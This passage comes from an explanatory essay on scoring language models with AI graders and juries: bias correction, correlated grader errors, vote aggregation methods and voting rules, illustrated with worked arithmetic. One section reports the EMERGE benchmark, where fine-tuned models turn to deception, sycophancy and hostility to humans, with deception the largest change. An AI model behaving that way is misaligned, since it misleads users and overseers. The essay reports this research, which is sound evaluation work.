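On biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the raw scores put it well behind. The shared correction made that error 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4. In all four columns, the 95% interval for the shared correction excluded zero, so an evaluator would have been confident in the wrong conclusion. Using separate error rates removed that false confidence, but the interval with Mistral Large on biology was wide, from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ put the correct model ahead on biology, although its estimates of the gap were about three times too large. Its estimates on mathematics were close to the truth.

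Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval for the difference between them. A large difference is a good reason not to share error rates between models, but a small one is weaker evidence that sharing is safe. On mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still favoured the wrong model. Measuring J for each model also requires gold labels for each, so sharing saves less labour than intended.

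Another option is to group answers by kind, such as short and long, measure the grader's error rates in each group, correct each group's score and then average. Lee and colleagues propose this as an extension. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the true score and the grader's error rates together, and has a similar version. Grouping can help if the models differ mainly in the length or style of their answers, but each group needs enough gold items.

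Comparisons between models are especially unreliable when the models are better than the grader. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that the grader can then rank them in exactly the wrong order. For example, suppose a grader answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions itself and passes a model's answer if the two match. The grader gets 840 right. Models A and B get the same 840 right, plus 50 more for A and 100 more for B. Every question that a model gets right and the grader gets wrong counts against the model, so A matches the grader on 950 questions and B on only 900. B is the better model but gets the lower score, even though the grader's verdicts are correct 84% of the time for both.

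A grader that agrees with the gold labels on a share r of items can have a bias as large as 1 − r in either direction. With 85% agreement, each model's score can be off by up to 15 points, so two models' true scores may have to differ by more than 30 points before the raw scores are sure to rank them correctly.

### The most that a grader can save

Correcting each model's score with human labels of its own answers removes the bias. Dorner and colleagues show that the number of labels the grader saves depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the gold labels. With unlimited graded answers, the best unbiased method multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², so n human labels give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) labels without the grader. In the example with error rates of 0.9 and 0.7 and a true rate of 70%, ρ² is 0.375, so 100 labels with the grader are at most as precise as 160 without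 it.

Their main theorem is that ρ² can't exceed one half if the grader is no better at the task than the model it grades. However many answers the grader scores, it can't save more than half of the labels. For yes-or-no questions, the reason is fairly simple. The square of the correlation can be written as

ρ² = J × (share of passes that are right + share of fails that are right − 1).

The grader fails an answer when it disagrees with the model, and then exactly one of them is right. If the grader is no more accurate than the model overall, it is right in at most half of their disagreements, so at most half of its fails are correct. The bracket is therefore at most one half. Since J is at most 1, ρ² is also at most one half.

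In experiments on MT-Bench and MMLU (an older version of MMLU-Pro), Dorner and colleagues rarely saw a grader cut the number of labels needed by more than half, and only when the best models of the time graded much weaker ones. A developer with a new model that beats all others has no stronger grader to use. The bound may not apply if the grader has help that the model lacked, such as a reference answer, because the grader can then be more accurate than the model.

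Savings can be far below one half. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared 33 grader set-ups from six model families with 4,501 ratings from a survey in which workers rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The scale ran from 1 to 9, and 7 or more meant that the answer was usable without edits.

Workers found 61.1% of the answers acceptable. The graders' figures ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, which gave nearly every answer the same score. Most graders were better at ranking answers. When a worker gave two answers different scores, 25 of the 33 grader set-ups agreed with the worker about which was better at least 60% of the time, counting a tie as half. A simple statistical model based on word counts agreed 64.3% of the time, almost as often as the best grader, at 65.8%.

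How well a grader ordered answers was a poor guide to the accuracy of its acceptance rate. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly chose a grader on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. When they chose the one that ordered answers best, its acceptance rate was off by an average of 10.5 points. When they chose the one with the most accurate acceptance rate, the average error was 5.8 points. Choosing the grader whose average score was closest to the workers' gave the worst results. This method always selected GPT-OSS-120B, whose average was only 0.12 points from theirs but which accepted 78.4% of the answers.

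Correcting the graders' scores with human ratings removed nearly all of the bias in the average score. But when the cut-off of 7 was applied to the corrected scores, the acceptance rate was still off by a median of 10.7 points. Correcting the acceptance rate directly reduced the error to 0.1 points or less. A constant calculated from the human ratings alone did equally well, so a corrected score can be unbiased even if the grader contributes nothing.

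The corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. By the formula above, 100 human ratings plus the best grader would be worth at most about 109 human ratings. Lyu and Thompson confirmed this by hiding most of the ratings and estimating the average and the acceptance rate from the rest. The simplest version of PPI++ changed the typical error by between −4% and +2% relative to human ratings alone. A more elaborate version, which also corrected the graders' scores, gave wider intervals than human ratings alone at every sample size they tried.

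The graders may have saved so few labels partly because each answer had only one worker's rating. Workers disagree with one another, as HealthBench's physicians did, and this limits how closely any grader can match their ratings. The result therefore shows only that the graders save almost no labels when each label is a single worker's opinion, not that their scores carry almost no information about quality.

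## Nine graders whose errors coincide

Correcting a grader's scores takes human labels, often nearly as many as scoring the answers by hand. A jury is meant to make the verdicts more accurate before any correction. The other graders can outvote one that is wrong if they make their mistakes on different items, but voting changes little if they all make mistakes on the same ones.

### Why more jurors should help

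In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that the accuracy of a jury's majority vote approaches 100% as the jury grows, provided that every juror is right more than half of the time and the jurors make their mistakes independently.

Suppose three independent jurors are each right on 70% of items. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of items, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%. With five jurors this rises to 83.7%, and with nine to 90.1%. Under the same theorem, voting lowers accuracy when each juror is right less than half the time. If nine independent jurors are each right on 40% of items, their majority is right on only 27%. If nine jurors always vote the same way, their majority is as accurate as any one of them.

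In 2024, GPT-4 was the usual choice of single grader. *Replacing Judges with Juries*, from Cohere, compared it with a panel of three smaller models from different developers. The graders decided whether an answer to a factual question contained the reference answer. The table shows their kappa with human verdicts on three sets of questions.

| Grader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
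| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost seven to eight times less to run. But much of its lead on Natural Questions came from GPT-4's prompt, since an instruction not to overthink raised GPT-4's kappa there from 0.627 to 0.725. The benefit of voting itself is the panel's score minus its best member's, which was +0.014, +0.004 and −0.006 on the three sets.

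### Nine graders and 100 annotators per item

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far a larger jury falls short of Condorcet's ideal. Its nine graders came from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

The items came from ChaosNLI, a collection of short reasoning problems, each labelled by 100 people. In two of its datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). In the third, AlphaNLI, the task is to pick the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally among those with low, medium and high human disagreement. The gold label was the one that the most annotators chose.

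For each grader, Kohli wrote down a list of 1,000 zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever the grader's label differed from the gold label. This list is the grader's error vector. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two such lists. Suppose two graders are each wrong on 300 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 90 items. If they are both wrong on 172, then

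phi = (0.172 − 0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.39.

That is close to the average for the 36 pairs of graders on MNLI, which was 0.391.

A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, turns the average correlation into an effective number of votes. The average of k votes with correlation φ varies as much as the average of

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. For the nine graders on MNLI, this gives

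9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18,

with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31. Five of the graders would already provide 1.96 effective votes on average. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would provide only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

### The jury and its best member

Kohli also estimated how accurate the jury would have been if its members had erred independently. The estimate used each grader's error rates for each label, measured separately at the three levels of human disagreement. A program then drew the nine votes independently, 10,000 times for each item, and took the majority each time. The table also includes a test on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench.

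| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Jury accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single grader | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Jury with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Shortfall from independence | 22.0 points | 14.0 points | 7.6 points | 6.8 points |

The jury beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000. On SNLI, it scored 6.5 points below its best member. Adding a grader could lower the jury's accuracy. On MNLI, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and six of the nine possible removals raised it at least slightly.

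Unanimous verdicts were also less trustworthy than they seemed. All nine graders chose the same label on 319 MNLI items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Kohli calculates that the rate would have been about 0.02% if the graders' errors had been independent.

Choosing graders from different companies did little to prevent shared errors. The two pairs from the same family, OpenAI's and Meta's, had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. Two pairs are too few to measure the effect of family well, but the three highest correlations were all between models from different families. The highest was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lowest was 0.16, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, so a team can find less similar graders by measuring the correlations.

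Kohli suggests that the Cohere panel did well because the study compared it with its average member. But the study lists every member's results, and they fit Kohli's own results fairly well. The panel was about as good as its best member and clearly better than its weakest.

### Finding the best grader takes gold labels

A jury still protects against a bad choice of grader, because an evaluator without gold labels doesn't know which grader is best and can't safely carry the answer over from another task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate grader on SNLI and RewardBench, but Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on MNLI. Claude was right on 68.3% of items there, 3.7 points below the jury. The nine graders averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so picking one at random would have meant scoring 4.5 points below the jury on average.

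An evaluator who has enough gold labels to tell the graders apart can compare them directly and may not need the jury.

### Shared mistakes or debatable labels

Kohli counts every difference from the gold label as a mistake, but some gold labels are debatable. Only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items had a label that at least 80% of annotators chose. On 51 items, all nine graders differed from the gold label, though they did not always choose the same label as each other. On 22 of these items, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the gold label. Across all 51, an average of 35% of annotators had chosen the jury's answer.

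Wrong gold labels can make independent graders look correlated. Suppose nine graders make independent mistakes and are each right on 95% of two-way choices, but 5% of the gold labels are wrong. On those items, nearly all of the graders count as wrong together. The correlation between two graders' measured errors is then

(0.0475 − 0.095²) / (0.095 × 0.905) = 0.45,

where 0.095 is each grader's measured error rate and 0.0475 is the share of items on which both seem wrong. By Kish's formula, the nine graders would have only 2.0 effective votes, although their real mistakes have nothing in common.

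The graders and the annotators may also have followed different conventions. Kohli's prompt named the three labels without defining them. In an invented example, "A dog is running on a beach" and "A cat is asleep on a sofa" contradict each other if both must describe the same scene, and are neutral otherwise. If all nine graders assume one scene and most annotators don't, the graders' shared "error" is a different reading of the task. Some of the data fit this explanation. In 26 of the 51 items that every grader got wrong, the typical mistake was to answer "contradiction", a label that was correct for only 16.5% of items overall.

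Kohli has two main replies. On the 179 items where annotators largely agreed, the graders still had only 2.67 effective votes, and on RewardBench, where the correct choice doesn't depend on a vote among annotators, they had 1.99. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding some randomness to the graders' replies left the MNLI figure between 2.15 and 2.17, and asking for written reasoning lowered it to 1.94.

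The RewardBench figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small share of wrong labels could produce it, as in the example above. The accuracies are better evidence. In that example, the jury would match 95% of the gold labels and each grader only 90.5%, but on RewardBench the jury scored 2.8 points below Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wrong labels alone can't cause that, so most of the graders must sometimes have made the same mistake on an item that a better grader got right.

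The effective number of votes also falls when some items are harder than others. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item, so the labels for any given item are independent. They still counted as 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. By Kish's formula, nine such labels would count as 3.9 to 5.5 votes, which is a fairer standard for the nine graders than nine full votes. The graders' 2.2 to 2.5 votes fall short of that standard by a factor of about two, instead of the factor of about four when measured against nine full votes.

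### Estimating each juror's reliability from votes alone

A simple majority gives every juror the same weight. If the jurors are independent, more accurate ones should count for more. On a yes-or-no question, the best weight for a juror who is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). This is 2.20 for a juror who is right 90% of the time and 0.85 for one who is right 70% of the time, so one 90% juror outweighs two 70% jurors.

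Finding these weights seems to require gold labels, but Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to do without them in 1979. It repeats a few steps:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each item's label.
2. Work out how often each juror departs from the guessed labels, separately for each label.
3. Use those error rates to weight the votes and guess the labels again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop changing.

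The method assumes that jurors make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. Suppose instead that five jurors are each right on 80% of items, but A, B and C always vote the same way. These three always form the majority, so the method initially estimates their accuracy at 100%. D and E agree with them on only 68% of items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and are therefore given less weight. The final labels are those of A, B and C, with an accuracy of 80% and a stated confidence close to 100%. Someone who knew that the three were copies could count them as one vote alongside D and E, and get 89.6% of the labels right.

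On Kohli's data, Dawid and Skene's method scored 1.3 points below a simple majority vote on MNLI and 0.8 points above it on AlphaNLI, with almost no difference on the other two datasets. Weighting each grader by its accuracy on gold labels never gained more than 0.2 points, because the weights were too similar. On MNLI, the accuracies of the five worst graders add up to 3.30 and those of the four best to 2.78, so the weights can't overturn a five-to-four vote. A method that gave less weight to graders with correlated errors gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI.

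These experiments show that three particular methods failed to find good weights. Kohli goes too far in concluding that the problem lies in the votes and that no weighting scheme can get around it. Giving all of the weight to the best grader is also a weighting scheme, and it would close 46% of the shortfall on SNLI, 41% on RewardBench and 33% on AlphaNLI.

### Modelling which jurors vote together

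Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, try to learn the dependence between jurors from the votes. Ising models come from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. In this version each juror j votes vⱼ = 0 or 1, and the probability of a set of votes, given the true label, is proportional to

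exp(Σ hⱼvⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖvⱼvₖ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of jurors. The number hⱼ reflects how readily a juror votes 1, and Wⱼₖ how strongly two jurors tend to vote 1 together.

If the W values are the same for both true labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that account for jurors who tend to vote alike. If the W values differ between labels, the pattern of agreement among jurors is also evidence about the label. For example, jurors might nearly always agree on toxic comments but often split on harmless ones.

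Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three jurors, two of which nearly always vote alike but split on one item. A method that uses each juror's correct error rates but assumes independence assigns a 97% probability to label 1 for that item. The model that accounts for the dependence assigns 96% to label 0. The example is rather contrived, since the two similar jurors usually vote for the wrong label when the true label is 0, and this set of votes would occur on only about one item in 400. It does prove that correct error rates for each juror aren't enough.

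A further experiment tested six graders, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on three yes-or-no tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is accurate. None of the methods for combining the graders' votes used gold labels.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
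| Ising model, same dependence for both labels | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, separate dependence for each label | 90% | 79% | 68% |

Gains of 8 to 10 points over a majority vote are much larger than any Kohli found. They contradict Kohli's general claim that better aggregation can't help, but not Kohli's measurements, which cover other tasks and simpler methods. The effective number of votes describes how much an average of the votes varies, and doesn't limit what a method can learn from which graders voted together.

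However, the comparison leaves out the best single grader, so it doesn't show whether the improved jury would beat its best member. The larger model also has many parameters to estimate. For each label, six jurors require 6 values of h and 15 of W, and nine jurors require 9 and 36. The table's results used 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task.

### Weighting jurors by their consistency

When graders compare answers in pairs, their own contradictions provide a clue to their reliability. A grader that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must be wrong at least once. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, build on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every text i a quality score sᵢ and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one text wins. Their method, BT-sigma, adds a number σ for each juror:

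P(juror k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ) / σₖ)).

If one text scores 2 points more than another, the probability of preferring it should be 88% for a juror with a σ of 1 and 62% for a juror with a σ of 4. The method finds the quality scores and σ values that best fit all the jurors' stated probabilities. A juror whose preferences form no consistent order ends up with a large σ and little influence.

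Qian and colleagues tested eight small open models on SummEval, which has 16 summaries for each of 100 news articles. The σ values closely tracked how often each model contradicted itself and were also a good guide to which models agreed best with people. The combined ranking had an average Spearman correlation of 0.505 with human scores, compared with 0.494 for an equally weighted jury using the same kind of model and 0.504 for the best single grader, Gemma 2 9B.

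This result agrees with Kohli's. Even with good weights, the jury was only about as good as its best member. The weighting reached that level without human labels, on a jury that included one very poor grader. That would be useful to an evaluator who can't tell which grader is best, though the method works only with models whose answer probabilities are available. If most of the jurors consistently prefer longer summaries, however, BT-sigma will give them high weights. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that no method can distinguish such a majority from a correct one without gold labels.

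### Whether to drop weak jurors

Kohli's results suggest removing the weaker graders. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues for keeping them, but with the different goal of having the jury give an accurate probability that an answer is the better one. Li measures success by log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

In theory, adding a juror can't worsen the best probability estimate the votes allow. A juror who is right 30% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time, because an evaluator who knows this can reverse that juror's votes. A weak juror's dissent may also mark an item as uncertain. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate each juror's error rates, and a poor estimate can do more harm than leaving the juror out.

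Li used between 38 and 174 graders on each of four benchmarks, fitting on half of the gold labels and testing on the other half. When the aim was to pick the right answer, dropping graders improved accuracy a good deal. On JudgeBench, the majority of 38 graders was right on 70.4% of pairs, a weighted vote of all 38 on 73.9%, and a weighted vote of the three most accurate on 80.3%. The accuracies of the benchmark's 32 original graders ranged from 54% to 84%, so the best of them probably beat all of these juries. On RewardBench, cutting 104 graders to five raised accuracy from 93.6% to 95.9%. These results support Kohli.

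The argument for keeping the full jury depends on a further step, which uses a formula with three adjustable numbers to rescale the jury's probabilities to fit the gold labels. After this step, the full jury had a lower log loss than the top five graders on all four benchmarks, for example 0.016 against 0.019 on JudgeBench.

But the same rescaling also raised the accuracy of the plain majority on JudgeBench from 70.4% to 100%, which should not be possible. The formula uses only the share of jurors who favour an answer, so it can't tell a correct majority from a wrong one of the same size. The data probably coded the correct answer as 1 in every pair, so the formula could learn to predict 1 whatever the votes were. If so, the small differences in log loss would reflect almost nothing about the jurors. Li's argument may still be right in principle, but these experiments are weak evidence for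 it.

### How much votes can reveal without gold labels

Methods that use only votes also face a limit that more items can't remove. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) examine when graders' scores would be enough to rank models correctly if data were unlimited.

If a pass-or-fail grader makes mistakes at the same rates on every model's answers and passes good answers more often than bad ones, the model with the higher pass rate is the better one. Its true share of good answers remains unknown, because many combinations of error rates and true shares would produce the same pass rate.

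With three or more grades, even the order can be uncertain. In an invented example, a grader gives two models these scores:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Model B | 30% | 50% | 20% |

Both models average 1.9, but graders with two different faults would produce exactly the same table. If the grader's only fault is giving a 2 to half of the answers that deserve a 3, Model A's true average is 2.2 and Model B's is 2.1. If its only fault is instead giving a 2 to 40% of the answers that deserve a 1, Model A's true average is 1.63 and Model B's is 1.70, so the order reverses.

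Vossler and colleagues prove that adding more graders doesn't solve this in general. They recommend stating assumptions about the graders' errors and checking whether the ranking holds under different ones. In this example, gold labels for a sample of the answers that received a 2 would show whether the grader had scored good answers too low or bad ones too high.

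## Recording every vote and choosing the voting rule

Kohli could measure how often nine graders made the same mistakes because the data included every grader's label on every item. A team that saves only the jury's final verdicts can't do this, and it would have to pay for all the grading again to find out which juror was too lenient or what another voting rule would have decided.

### A small vote matrix

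Here is an invented vote matrix for six answers and five jurors. People have labelled three of the answers.

| Answer | Juror 1 | Juror 2 | Juror 3 | Juror 4 | Juror 5 | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | – |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | good |
| 3 | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail | bad |
| 4 | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | bad |
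| 5 | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail | – |
| 6 | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | – |

Juror 4 passed all six answers, while the others passed three on average. Juror 4 may be too lenient, or the others may be too strict. Juror 4 passed both of the answers that the gold labels mark as bad, which suggests that it is too lenient. Two answers are too few to be sure, but they are a good reason to read Juror 4's explanations.

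The jurors split three to two on answers 3, 4 and 6. Answer 6 has no gold label, so someone with time to label one more contested answer should choose that one. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), human review of such disagreements exposed a faulty grader. Two graders checked answers for words on a banned list. People examined 18 verdicts on which OpenAI's model disagreed with the other grader and found that the model was wrong in 16. It had either reported a banned word that wasn't in the answer or objected to a word that wasn't on the list.

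The matrix also makes it possible to recount the votes under other rules:

| Rule | Answers that pass | Labelled answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 2 of 3 |
| One fail vote is enough to fail an answer | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Two fail votes are enough | 1, 2 | 3 of 3 |
| All five jurors must vote to fail it | all six | 1 of 3 |
| Majority without Juror 4, ties fail | 1, 2 | 3 of 3 |

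The same 30 votes give pass rates from 17% to 100%, depending on the voting rule. When all five jurors must agree to fail an answer, no answer fails, because Juror 4 never votes to fail. Dropping Juror 4 creates ties on answers 4 and 6, so the team also has to decide how to treat ties. Two rules match all three gold labels, but three labels are far too few to choose a rule.

Answer 1 has five pass votes and no gold label. A bad answer would have the same row if all the jurors overlooked the same kind of error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the share of items that every grader got wrong. Choosing the best grader for each item would not correct those errors, so some of the gold labels should go to answers on which the jurors are unanimous.

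### What each row must record

A table of passes and fails is enough for a recount, but not for finding out why a vote was wrong. Each vote needs a record of:

- the item, with the exact text that the juror saw;
- the full version name of the model, its settings and the version of the grader prompt;
- the juror's raw reply, and the vote that the program extracted from it;
- the original score, if the juror gave one, as well as the pass or fail;
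- the number of the run, if the same model votes more than once;
- the reason for any missing vote, such as a refusal, a crash or an unreadable reply.

The model version matters because providers update their models. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses graders to find faults in its products' output. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that an upgrade to one grader's model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day. The team needed some time to confirm that the products had not become worse.

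The grader's raw reply matters because the program that interprets it can make mistakes. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a grader that replied with words such as CORRECT or INCORRECT. The program looked for CORRECT first and, because INCORRECT contains that word, counted every wrong answer as right. A very small model therefore appeared to answer every trivia question correctly on its first attempt. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had read some of its wrong answers. They had saved the conversations, so they could grade them again within minutes. A team that also saves the raw replies can run a corrected program on them without grading again.

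### Two graders of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained further on something narrow, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark for this called EMERGE, with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They trained each of eight open models on 13 datasets and measured how much its behaviour changed each time.

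Two graders, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1-mini, scored the responses from 0 to 100, and a score below 30 counted as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues calculated each grader's results separately before averaging them, and published both sets. The graders ranked the eight models in the same order and agreed closely with each other, with an average kappa of 0.80 across the eight behaviours. They agreed less with human labels, with average kappas of 0.59 for Llama and 0.60 for GPT-4.1-mini.

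In the table, a dash means that the paper gives no separate figure.

| Behaviour | Llama and human | GPT-4.1-mini and human | Llama and GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.71 | 0.89 | – |
| Sycophancy | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Deception | 0.44 | 0.36 | – |
| Dangerous content | 0.53 | 0.70 | above 0.88 |
| Hostility to humans | 1.00 | 0.72 | above 0.88 |
| Abusive content | 0.51 | 0.59 | above 0.88 |
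| Discrimination | 0.61 | 0.57 | above 0.88 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Part of the gap comes from the choice of items. The last column covers nearly five million responses, most of them probably easy to grade. The human labels cover 425 responses, which the researchers chose from seven groups, including refusals, incoherent responses, responses on which two earlier graders had disagreed, and clear cases. One person did all the labelling, and the human columns use only about 22 test items per behaviour. The 95% interval for Llama on dangerous content runs from 0 to 0.86.

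The low figures for deception still matter, because deception was the largest change for nine of the 13 datasets. Both graders could misjudge it in the same way and still agree and produce the same ranking. The matching rankings show only that the choice between these two graders doesn't affect the order.

Domingues and colleagues also used the human labels to compare ways of combining the two graders. These figures come from the part of the gold set they used to choose the graders. "Reweighted" means each response counts in proportion to how common its group is.

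| Rule for calling a response misaligned | Kappa with human | Kappa, reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's score is below 30 | 0.740 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4.1-mini's score is below 30 | 0.624 | 0.525 |
| The average score is below 30 | 0.729 | 0.582 |
| Both scores are below 30 | 0.706 | 0.597 |
| Either score is below 30 | 0.660 | 0.547 |

In the first column, no combination beats Llama alone. In the second, requiring both scores to be below 30 does slightly better, but the difference means little. The researchers labelled about one in 60 of the refusals and one in 920 of the clearly aligned responses, so a few responses dominate the result after reweighting. It is only as precise as a result from about 35 equally weighted items.

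A public spreadsheet on emergent misalignment lists the individual scores that GPT-4o, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1 8B gave to 400 responses from one specially trained model, so anyone can try a different cut-off or drop a grader. It also has human labels for 100 responses. Its creators chose those 100 to include many that graders had flagged, disagreed on or scored near the cut-off. The sample is therefore useful for finding graders' mistakes, but the share of its responses that people called misaligned is a poor estimate of how often the model misbehaves.

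Suppose graders flag 60 of 400 responses, and 40 of those 60 are misaligned, along with 10 of the other 340. The true rate is 50 in 400, or 12.5%. If people label all 60 flagged responses and a random 40 of the others, they will find about 41 misaligned responses among those 100. To estimate the true rate, an analyst has to count each of the 40 unflagged responses as 8.5 responses (340 / 40), which requires a record of how likely each response was to be chosen for labeling.

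### Weighted and equal votes

CAREBench is a child-safety benchmark with 500 prompts. Some imitate adults who want help to manipulate children, and others imitate children who have become too dependent on an AI system. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as graders. Each scored a response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe), and the combined score was

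0.70 × Opus + 0.25 × GPT + 0.05 × Gemini.

A response counted as unacceptable if its combined score was 1.7 or more. This rule had a kappa of 0.55 with human labels, compared with 0.50 when the three scores had equal weight. When the graders gave only a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable, a majority vote and a rule that needed only one "unacceptable" both had a kappa of 0.46. Two parents who judged the same responses to 30 prompts had a kappa of 0.52 with each other.

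The weighted rule is close to using Opus alone. If Opus gives a 2 and the others give a 1, the total is 1.40 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 1.70, so any score above 1 from Opus makes a response unacceptable. If Opus gives a 1, the response is unacceptable only if GPT gives at least a 4, or if GPT gives a 3 and Gemini gives a 5. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues don't report the kappa for Opus alone, so it is unclear whether the other two graders helped. They also chose the weights and cut-off that best fitted the human labels, so the lead over equal weights may be smaller on new data.

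The cut-off mattered more than the weights. Without examples in the prompt, a majority vote that counted scores of 3 or more as unacceptable had a kappa of 0.36, while a weighted average of the graders' scores with a cut-off of 1.1 reached 0.50. Comparing the two rules requires the graders' saved scores, not just the verdicts.

The choice of weights had little effect on the benchmark's broad conclusions. Opus 4.6 had a relatively low failure rate and GPT-5.4 a high one with the chosen weights, with equal weights, and with Opus removed from the jury. The researchers had kept the individual votes, so they could also use 7,489 of them to test whether graders graded models from their own family more leniently.

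### Letting a minority fail an answer

The graders that Jain and colleagues tested on programming feedback missed most of the invalid comments. A majority vote makes graders like these even more lenient. Suppose five independent jurors each have a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, roughly the figures from that study. A majority catches an invalid comment only if at least three of them vote to fail it, which has a probability of

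10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 10.4%.

If one fail vote is enough to reject a comment, the jury misses an invalid comment only when all five jurors pass it. It therefore catches 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76.3% of invalid comments. But a valid comment needs five pass votes, so sensitivity falls to 0.96⁵ = 81.5%.

| Fail votes needed to fail a comment | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.5% | 76.3% |
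| 2 | 98.5% | 36.7% |
| 3 (majority) | 99.9% | 10.4% |
| 5 (unanimous) | almost 100% | 0.1% |

If 75 of 1,000 comments are invalid, as in Jain and colleagues' data, the single veto catches 57 of them but also fails 171 valid comments. That may be acceptable if a person checks every failed comment. But the veto gives a poor estimate of the model's pass rate, 77% instead of 92.5%.

Jain and colleagues used 14 graders and found that rejecting a comment when at least four of them failed it worked best. This "minority veto" passed 95.5% of the valid comments and caught 30.9% of the invalid ones, while a majority vote caught 19.2%. Fourteen independent jurors with the error rates above would catch about 48% with a four-vote veto and only about 4% with a majority. The real results are closer together because graders tend to catch and miss the same invalid comments. More than a quarter of the invalid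 comments received no fail votes, so even a one-vote veto would have missed them.

The researchers judged each rule by how well it estimated the share of valid comments from each of six models. The largest error was 4.8 percentage points for the majority vote, 2.8 for the veto, and 1.2 for a regression that used gold labels to correct for each grader's error rates. But the veto's small error depends on two kinds of mistake cancelling out. With 925 valid and 75 invalid comments, the veto would fail about 42 valid ones and pass about 52 invalid ones, for a pass rate of 93.5%, close to the true 92.5%. Only 23 of the roughly 65 comments it failed would be invalid. With the same error rates, a model whose comments were valid only half the time would get a pass rate of 82%.

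The researchers also needed gold labels to find the best number of fail votes to require. They chose four because it gave the smallest error on these six models, so the error could be larger on a new model.

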